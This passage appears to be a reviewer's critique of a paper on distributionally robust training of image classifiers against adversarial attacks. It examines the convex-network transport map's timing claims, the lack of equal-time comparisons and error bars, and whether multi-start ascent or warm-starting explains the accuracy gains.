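The new methods are the most accurate against attacks, and they lose less accuracy on unaltered images than the other adversaries do. The paper describes the convex-network map as faster than every other DRO baseline, but penalised gradient ascent took a third of the map's time. The paper also describes the times as whole runs in some places and single epochs in another, so the ratios are more reliable than the absolute values. The ratios still need care, because the fixed-distance and penalised searches both used 20 steps with the same step-size rule, yet one took twice as long as the other.

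There is no comparison at equal time. In the time the convex-network map needed, the fixed-distance method could have taken about six times as many ascent steps, or trained with several restarts per image. The accuracies also have no error bars, though a gain of seven to nine points under attack is probably too large to be noise.

Wasted transport may not be the main reason for the gain. Penalised gradient ascent wasted an average squared distance of about 0.0008 in this test, and λ was 30, so the guaranteed shortfall in loss is only 0.024. Another sampling method wasted seven times as much and still did slightly better under AutoAttack. In a one-dimensional regression problem, multi-start ascent beat separate searches even though those searches waste no transport. The paper attributes that result to examples leaving poor local maxima for better points found by their neighbours. This might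 also explain much of the improvement on images.

The inner search can also take less computation if it doesn't start from scratch. Lowering λ from 60 to 30 in five stages, and keeping the convex-network map from one stage to the next, gave 58.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with 20 ascent steps per batch. With λ fixed at 30, reaching 58.8% took 50 steps per batch.
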